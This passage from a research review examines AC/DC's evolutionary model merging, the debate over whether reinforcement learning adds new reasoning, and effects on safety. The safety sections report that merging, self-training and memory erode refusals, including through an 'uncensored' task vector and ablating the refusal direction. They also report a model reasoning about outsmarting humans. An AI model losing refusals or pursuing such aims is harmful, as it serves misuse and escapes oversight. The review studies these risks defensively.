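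*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend, which was towards convergence. The system evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a language model repeatedly modifies programs to find one that does well against all previous winners. Keeping old winners as opponents helps prevent cycling.

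After a single round, the programs from different runs together defeated or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but each alone defeated only about 28%. Over more rounds, the programs became more general, doing better against human-written programs that the system had not encountered. Programs from independent runs also behaved more and more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate development of eyes in insects and mammals.

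The runs were therefore improving while becoming more alike. No measure of a single run, including its score, would have shown this. Nobody has reported a similar comparison for AC/DC, although Dai and colleagues made two Qwen2.5 runs from the same seeds and tasks.

Digital Red Queen's design also makes later changes smaller. Kumar and colleagues point out that each new opponent has less influence as the list grows. The second opponent makes up half of the opposition, but the hundredth makes up only 1%. AC/DC limits this effect by keeping at most 250 tasks active. If it selected models on all 1,000 accepted tasks, 71 new ones would be about 7% of the total instead of 28%. The limit keeps the models under pressure to change, but the program stops rewarding old skills once the tasks that require them leave the pool.

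## New skills or recombined old ones

AC/DC is meant to discover new capabilities, but "new" can mean several things. An evolved model might be able to:

- answer a question that every seed model fails in one attempt;
- answer a question that every seed would fail even in a great many attempts;
- use knowledge that none of the seeds contains;
- do something that no existing model can do.

If a seed has a 2% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it will almost certainly fail a single attempt but has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. A merged model that solves the puzzle every time is more useful than the seed, although the seed could already solve it occasionally.

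AC/DC's merged models clearly can answer some questions that their seed models get wrong when given one attempt. In the DeepSeek family, there is some evidence that they can also answer questions the seeds get wrong even when given several attempts. No published result shows a merged model using knowledge that its seeds lacked, or doing something no existing model can do.

### Seeds and merged models on the same tasks

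Dai and colleagues tested the seeds and the merged models on all the tasks accepted during each run. These are the shares solved by the best model of each kind:

| Family | Tasks | Best seed | Best merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1,117 | 50.58% | 61.32% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1,094 | 56.22% | 63.53% |
| Qwen3 | 1,044 | 56.61% | 62.55% |
| DeepSeek | 1,005 | 44.18% | 41.79% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 78.7% for Qwen2, comparing the three fittest merged models with the average of the three seeds. That average is low because the specialist seeds did badly on general tasks. The best merged model solved 21% more tasks than the best seed.

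Dai and colleagues also found that, in the Qwen2 run, merged models solved 153 tasks that all the seeds failed, and failed 23 that at least one seed solved. In the DeepSeek run, the figures were 100 and 149, so merging lost more tasks than it gained. This is surprising because AC/DC had its largest benchmark lead in the DeepSeek family.

The comparison favours the merged models in several ways. The run selected them for passing tasks like these, and the comparison used the fittest of them. AC/DC also rejects tasks that no current model solves, so once a seed drops out of the active population, tasks that only that seed could solve can no longer enter the pool.

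The seeds also had only one attempt each, at a temperature of 0, which means the model always picks the most likely next token. If each of the three seeds would solve a task in 20% of random attempts, all three would fail a single attempt about half the time.

Luck can't explain the Qwen2 result, because luck would produce similar numbers in both directions. The merged models were better at these tasks, but the count doesn't show how many of the 153 tasks the seeds would have solved with more attempts.

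The merged models' advantage was larger on 31 Qwen2.5 tasks that human reviewers judged unlike existing benchmarks. The best merged model solved 25 of these, and the best seed solved 19. The six-task difference is encouraging but too small to show that merging helps most with unfamiliar problems.

### What the merged models did differently

Some of the successes that Dai and colleagues show reflect habits rather than new skills. One task describes a box with five red, three blue and two green balls, and asks for the probability that two balls drawn from it are both red, given that at least one is red. The instructions ask for a fraction with no explanation. The mathematics seed followed them and answered 5/14, which is wrong. The merged model wrote out its working despite the instructions and correctly answered 2/7. The seed might also have succeeded if it had done the same.

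Another task is to prove Bertrand's postulate, that there is always a prime between n and 2n when n is greater than 1. Two of the seeds produced random symbols. The coding seed wrote a program that checks individual cases and added that a full proof was beyond the scope of its answer. The merged model produced something that looked like a proof, which Dai and colleagues count as correct.

The proof is invalid, but it was marked correct and so counted as evidence of a new capability. Its mistake is to infer that a number with no prime factor up to n must have one between n and 2n, but the number's prime factors can all be larger than 2n. For example, if n is 3, the number is 2 × 3! − 1 = 11, which is prime and larger than 6.

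Dai and colleagues also show three benchmark questions that a merged model answered correctly but that the mathematics and coding seeds, the general model in eight attempts, and the 72-billion-weight model all failed. Chance alone would produce some cases like this. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 22% chance of failing every attempt in one set of eight and succeeding at least once in a second set of eight.

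### Models selected for short answers

In one of the three examples, a physics question, most of the other models hit the length limit before finishing. AC/DC's 512-token limit during evolution favours models that reach an answer quickly. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the mathematics and coding benchmarks with a much shorter answer limit. The eight-model task forces' lead over the large models grew by an average of 5.7 points, with increases ranging from 1.5 points for DeepSeek to 11.5 for Qwen2.

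The Qwen2.5 results on Minerva, the competition mathematics benchmark, show where the advantage came from:

| Group | Usual limit | Short limit |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-weight model, 1 answer | 81.96 | 28.30 |
| General model, 8 answers | 88.58 | 39.84 |
| AC/DC, 8 models | 88.24 | 53.84 |
| Three seeds, 1 answer each | 82.44 | 46.22 |
| AC/DC, 3 models | 83.10 | 41.02 |

The large model needed more space than the short limit allowed; it hadn't become worse at mathematics. With eight answers each, AC/DC and the general model scored almost the same at the usual limit, but AC/DC scored 14 points higher at the short one.

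But the seeds could already give short answers. With three answers each, the seeds beat AC/DC by about five points at the short limit, and they also beat it on Minerva in the other two Qwen families. Selection probably preserved a tendency one of the specialists already had.

This is still useful because a developer who wants concise models can set a limit during evolution instead of designing a special reward. But it doesn't always work. At the short limit, the eight-model DeepSeek task force fell from 76.6 to 47.4 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, while the general model's score with eight attempts barely changed.

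### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly for reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Two of the researchers, Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also worked on Absolute Zero.

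They measured a single model's Coverage over many attempts, usually called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it solves only A, while the base model would almost certainly solve both.

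Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones. A model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did gain new ways of reasoning.

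One reply is *ProRL*, whose title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar findings, in which longer training increased Coverage where the base model was initially weak.

Another reply is that a fall in total Coverage can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight. At that rate, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't increase Coverage, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves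 some other problems within 256 attempts.

Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the set, its average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its Coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

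Some of this movement is due to chance. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 46% of the time, so the same model could fail one test and pass the next. Chen and colleagues analysed this noise separately. They also trained only on problems with no successes so far, which raised Coverage above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Their final method gives most weight to such problems. It raised Coverage with 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3% (16 to 19 problems) on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition. On the other three benchmarks, Coverage stayed within half a point of the base model's. The method largely prevented the usual losses, but there is less evidence that it produced new abilities.

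Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some digits much more often than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced Coverage. On the rare digits, it increased Coverage at first, but Coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Similarly, a language model may show clear gains in an unfamiliar area because it has little to forget there, while in mathematics its losses on easier problems may hide its gains.

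*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also gives a mixed answer. It looked at 29 arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But 2,000 further training steps, begun after progress seemed to have stopped, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper interprets as a modest gain in reasoning.

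Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. They still concluded that the model mainly learned to put its best solutions first, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal representation of reasoning errors hardly changed. By Yue and colleagues' measure, however, the 2.4-point rise is a small expansion.

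*Select and Improve* (2026) studied this question by controlling which strategies a model had seen. Some models learned to solve problems only by working forwards, others only by working backwards, and others both ways. Reinforcement learning taught the models that knew both strategies to choose the right one for each problem. The models that knew only one never discovered the other and made essentially no progress on problems that required it.

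*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training mostly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability. The later results fit this view, although most of these experiments used fairly small open models and mathematics problems.

The comparisons between AC/DC and its seeds stop at eight attempts, far fewer than the 256 or more used in this dispute. Even with eight attempts shared among them, the seeds had higher average Coverage than AC/DC in all three Qwen families. More attempts might increase their lead, or a task force of different models might keep finding new solutions after the seeds had stopped, but nobody has published a comparison with that many attempts.

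### Limits of a system that teaches itself

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul considers how far a system could improve by learning only from language it produces itself, which he calls Socratic learning. Such a system mainly needs feedback that points in the right direction and a continuing supply of varied data. Schaul proposes getting both from language games. A game here is a set of rules that can be written in code, under which one or more players exchange text and each receives a score at the end.

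AC/DC's tasks fit this definition, but their supply depends on the scientist model, which doesn't change. The feedback is reliable when a program can calculate the answer, but much less reliable when a language model has to judge a proof, as the Bertrand example shows.

AC/DC can also add very little knowledge, because the tasks only determine which models survive. There are 735,471 ways to choose a generation's 16 survivors from 24 candidates, so each choice can convey at most 19.5 bits. Fifty generations convey fewer than 1,000 bits, about as much as 120 characters of plain text. That is enough to identify a good mixture of the seed models, but far too little to teach a model chemistry.

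The scientist model probably has much knowledge that the evolving models lack, but AC/DC uses it only to write questions and grade answers. AC/DC doesn't train the evolving models on the scientist model's worked answers, a method that Yue and colleagues found could add new reasoning patterns. Dai and colleagues suggest adding fine-tuning, giving the scientist model access to web search, and eventually using the evolved models to write the tasks.

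A fixed task writer doesn't have to limit the evolving models to its own abilities, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A model that can't factor 8,633 can still write a program to check that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. In principle, the scientist model could set problems that it can't solve. But a problem could influence selection only if at least one of the evolving models solved it.

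The main counterargument is that new results don't require new skills. Every step in a proof may follow a familiar rule even though nobody has combined the steps before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can work this way, by improving a model at small subtasks until it can complete chains of reasoning that the base model never produced.

A model could start solving problems that were practically out of reach without learning any new kind of step, just by becoming more reliable at the steps it already knows. Suppose a problem requires 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing a success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time.

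Merging could have a similar effect by combining one seed's reliable steps with another's, even though two numbers are enough to specify any unmutated descendant of three seeds. The merged model could then give answers that no seed would produce in any realistic number of attempts. Merging couldn't supply an isolated fact that none of the seeds had learned, such as the date of an obscure battle.

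Recombination also needs a reliable checker, because most new combinations are wrong. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 100 wrong answers for each correct one. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem in mathematics, but AC/DC relies on judge models for many of its tasks.

### How to tell the explanations apart

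An experiment with invented facts could separate recombination from new knowledge. Researchers could fine-tune three seeds from one base model. The first would learn several thousand invented towns and which of 1,000 invented countries each one is in. The second would learn an eight-digit number for each country, and the third would remain a general model. AC/DC would then run as usual, without using the test questions as tasks.

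| Test question | What a correct answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Which country contains this town? | merging preserved knowledge from the first seed |
| What is this country's number? | merging preserved knowledge from the second seed |
| What is the sum of the numbers for these two towns' countries? | merging combined knowledge from both seeds |
| What is the number of a country that no seed has learned about? | a lucky guess or a leak of the answer |

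Neither specialist could answer the question about the sum except by guessing. There are about 500,000 possible pairs of countries, so even 1,000 guesses would rarely succeed. If the merged models answered such questions regularly, they could do something that no seed could do in any reasonable number of attempts, even though they contained no new facts.

Real skills need a different test, because nobody knows exactly what the seeds have learned. Researchers could start with the Qwen2 tasks that only merged models solved, keep those that a program can mark reliably, and give each seed 1,000 random attempts at each task, with a generous limit on answer length. If a seed failed every attempt at a task, its true success rate on that task would probably be below 0.3%. The merged models should take the same test on the tasks that only seeds solved, because testing in one direction would show only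 what merging gained or only what it lost.

If the seeds solved nearly all the tasks, merging would mainly have made existing abilities more reliable. Any tasks they couldn't solve would be good candidates for recombined skills. Researchers could then repeat the test with merged models made without selection, to find out whether random mixing would have done as well as evolution. They could also give the remaining tasks to the strongest current models to see whether the merged models could do anything that no existing model can.

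The seeds would have to produce 459,000 answers to cover all 153 tasks, more than four times as many as a run needs to test all its new models. But most of the answers would be short, and the seeds are small.

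## Effects on safety training and oversight

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as a request to write malware. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so a process that keeps changing the weights can weaken the refusals. AC/DC selects models for coherent answers and success on tasks, but doesn't test refusals. In their ethics statement, Dai and colleagues say they identify no concerns because they only tested models on synthetic and benchmark tasks. This describes the experiments accurately, but a run is meant to produce models for people to use.

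### What merging does to refusals

Crossover can dilute refusal training. Suppose the general seed learned to refuse harmful requests and the two specialists did not. A descendant with a 20% share of the general seed has a fifth of the weight changes behind the refusals, though its refusals may not weaken in the same proportion. If an unusual draw gives the general seed a share of −20%, crossover subtracts a fifth of those changes instead of adding them.

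*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured dilution directly by mixing instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to roughly the base model's level, while scores on hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That argument doesn't apply to AC/DC, which also mixes in specialist models that may be less safe than the base model.

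Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging specialists into a safety-trained model without precautions made it less safe. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, found that the damage depends on the models. They made 120 merged models by adding either a mathematics skill or an "uncensored" task vector, from a model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, to three general models. They then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests. These are the shares with which the models complied:

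| General model | Before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The apparent improvement with mathematics came largely from how the judge models scored requests for copyrighted text. Merging in a harmless skill therefore left the two safer models about as safe as before and made the weakest one less safe. The four merging methods gave nearly identical results, which suggests the choice of seeds matters more than the merging method. However, Ma and colleagues added each skill to a complete general model, whereas in AC/DC, giving a specialist a larger share reduces the general model's share.

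Ability tests can miss a loss of refusal behavior. In a separate check, Ma and colleagues removed from the Qwen model's weights the direction most closely tied to refusal. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 20% to 64%, while the model's score on school arithmetic fell only from 80% to 79%. Its skill vector in an AC/DC run would probably have changed little.

Selection could favour models that refuse less, because even a sensible refusal scores 0 on a task. Suppose 5 of the 250 active tasks are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about storing pesticides safely, and most models refuse them. A model that answers all five correctly gains two percentage points of fitness, a sizeable advantage among closely matched models. Dominated novelty search would add to this advantage by treating the ability to answer these tasks as a rare skill. This matters only if the scientist model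 writes such tasks.

The effect of mutation on safety training is unknown. The directions that mutation rescales may or may not include the ones that refusals depend on, and no one appears to have published measurements of refusals after mutation.

Merging can also be used to repair safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues mixed specialists' task vectors with task vectors from safety training (*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*) and got safer specialists that were still useful. *SafeMERGE* merges a fine-tuned model with a safety-trained one, but only in the layers that have moved away from safe behaviour.

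### Drift during self-training

Researchers have measured the loss of refusals more thoroughly in models that train on tasks they invent. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after training with Absolute Zero on coding problems they set themselves. The first three columns give the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely, and the last gives the share of requests for malicious code that it refused:

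| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell, although the tasks the models made for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. The largest drops were in refusals to write malicious code. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterwards. Absolute Zero rewards the solver for correct answers and never for declining, so the models may have learned to treat any request for code as a problem to solve. Further safety training raised the smaller base model's HarmBench score to 62.75%, still below its original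 score.

None of these models was especially safe to begin with, whereas *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started with instruction-tuned models that refused nearly all harmful requests. After 500 steps of a self-training method called EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 70% in a Qwen3 model, from 99% to 75% in a Gemma model and from 96% to 72% in a Llama model. Absolute Zero's method produced a similar decline. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

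To prevent it, Liu and colleagues looked inside each model for features (recurring patterns of activity) that affect refusals. They found a set that made up less than 2% of the total. Switching these features off in the Llama model roughly halved its refusal rate, while switching off a random set of the same size had no consistent effect. They then changed the training objective to

task objective − λ × drift in the refusal features,

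where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without the penalty. The cost was a tendency to refuse harmless requests, which the paper puts at just under 18%. The paper is also inconsistent about λ, giving it as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. A value of 0.1 was probably too weak, because even 0.5 gave a refusal rate of only about 90% in the paper's own comparison.

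Drift can also happen without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a 480-billion-parameter coding model a written memory of strategies that had worked on earlier software problems. Its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat the memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that most of the stored memories that turned a safe response into an unsafe one were ordinary records of how to carry out a task.

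Choosing among several answers can make harmful responses more likely. Shao and colleagues evolved a workflow for coding problems that ended up generating three answers and combining them. It refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, compared with 36.3% for the single-answer version, because the last step favored more detailed answers even when they were more harmful. An AC/DC task force also needs a judge to choose among its answers. If each of eight models refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Eight independent samples from one model carry the same risk, but a task force may also include a model that no longer refuses most harmful requests.

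Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) reports a different warning sign. During training, a Llama model wrote in its reasoning about a new task that the aim was to outsmart both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans, which the paper calls an "uh-oh moment". The remark may simply reflect the proposer's job, since the proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver often fails. One remark is poor evidence of a lasting aim, but it does show that training on checkable coding problems leaves the model's intermediate reasoning largely unsupervised.

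### Control and creativity

Refusal tests cover known dangers. Testing for a skill that nobody has thought of is harder, and open-ended search is meant to find such skills. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between control and creativity.

What the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. In ordinary training, the reward is usually a direct translation of the goal, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. The resulting agents may also pursue something other than what was rewarded, as when people, who evolved under selection for survival and reproduction, use birth control.

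Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap can be desirable, because much of what people value, such as art and justice, goes beyond reproduction. Controlling a search tightly enough to prevent every bad surprise might also prevent the best surprises. But evolution helped shape the values people use to judge it, so the human case is weak evidence that another search would turn out well.

Hughes and colleagues worry that an open-ended system could discover knowledge with harmful uses as well as good ones, especially if it acts on its discoveries immediately. It might also satisfy the wording of its objective but not the intent, or keep pursuing a goal in new conditions where it no longer makes sense. They suggest adapting methods from reinforcement learning that limit risky exploration and large side effects.

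Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, go further, arguing that developers should deal with these risks before they deploy such systems. An open-ended system will later make things that an inspector could not have predicted, so the inspector's approval of its earlier outputs is little evidence that the later ones are safe. This is a good reason to keep testing, though unpredictable outputs are not always dangerous. Sheth and colleagues also argue that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together, but they support this with examples, not a proof or an experiment. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that making a system safer can sometimes reduce its ordinary task performance only slightly.

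The argument applies only weakly to AC/DC in its current form, because merging can't supply dangerous facts that none of the seeds contains. A more realistic danger is that a merged model combines one seed's specialist knowledge with another's willingness to answer anything. Checking each seed separately may not rule this out. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, cites work in which merging individually safe models produced unsafe behaviour that none of them had shown.

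### Task archives and safety criteria

AC/DC's records could also make oversight easier, because the accepted tasks and the models' skill vectors together form a rough map of the population's abilities. The task-writing method comes from Automated Capability Discovery, a system for finding what a model can do. In a study of 47 AC/DC tasks, three reviewers judged 69% to be unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of the benchmark tasks they saw. The accepted tasks may therefore reveal skills that a fixed test would miss. But they probably have gaps on dangerous subjects, where gaps matter most, because the scientist model may refuse to write tasks about them.

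Records of ancestry would help after a problem was found. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend tracing unsafe changes through a system's descendants, since removing the original source may leave copies of the problem behind. They also recommend safety checks during selection, so that later versions don't build on an unsafe shortcut.

AC/DC could use such a check as another minimal criterion, alongside its gibberish filter. Sheth and colleagues propose adding safety constraints to minimal criterion coevolution, the method that Brant and Stanley used with mazes. For example, the program could give every child 100 harmful requests and discard any model that refused fewer than 90. A model that refuses 95% of such requests would pass about 99% of the time, and one that refuses 75% would pass less than once in 1,000 times. Three requests,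 the number of questions in the gibberish filter, would be too few, because the second model would refuse all three 42% of the time. Testing all 400 children would take 40,000 answers, compared with up to 100,000 attempts at ordinary tasks.

It isn't clear whether anyone has tested a safety criterion in a coevolving population of language models. Sheth and colleagues propose theirs as a research direction, and Dai and colleagues say that finding the right minimal criteria is still an open problem. The closest working example is *Enmo Safety* (2026), which evolves the rules and instructions of a safety filter around a model whose weights stay fixed. It accepts a change only if the new version gives no more unsafe answers than its parent and refuses no more harmless requests. This rule prevents small losses from adding up. If every child could be one percentage point worse than its parent,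 a line of models could lose 50 points in 50 generations.

A safety test with a pass mark would still measure only what its questions cover. Ma and colleagues found that models with similar refusal rates on plain requests can differ greatly in how well they withstand deliberate attacks. The program also has to create and run a model before rejecting it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a harder benchmark, in which a search must find good solutions without trying a dangerous one. Running a bad candidate does little harm if the model only writes text in a sealed test, but an agent connected to real systems could do damage during the test.
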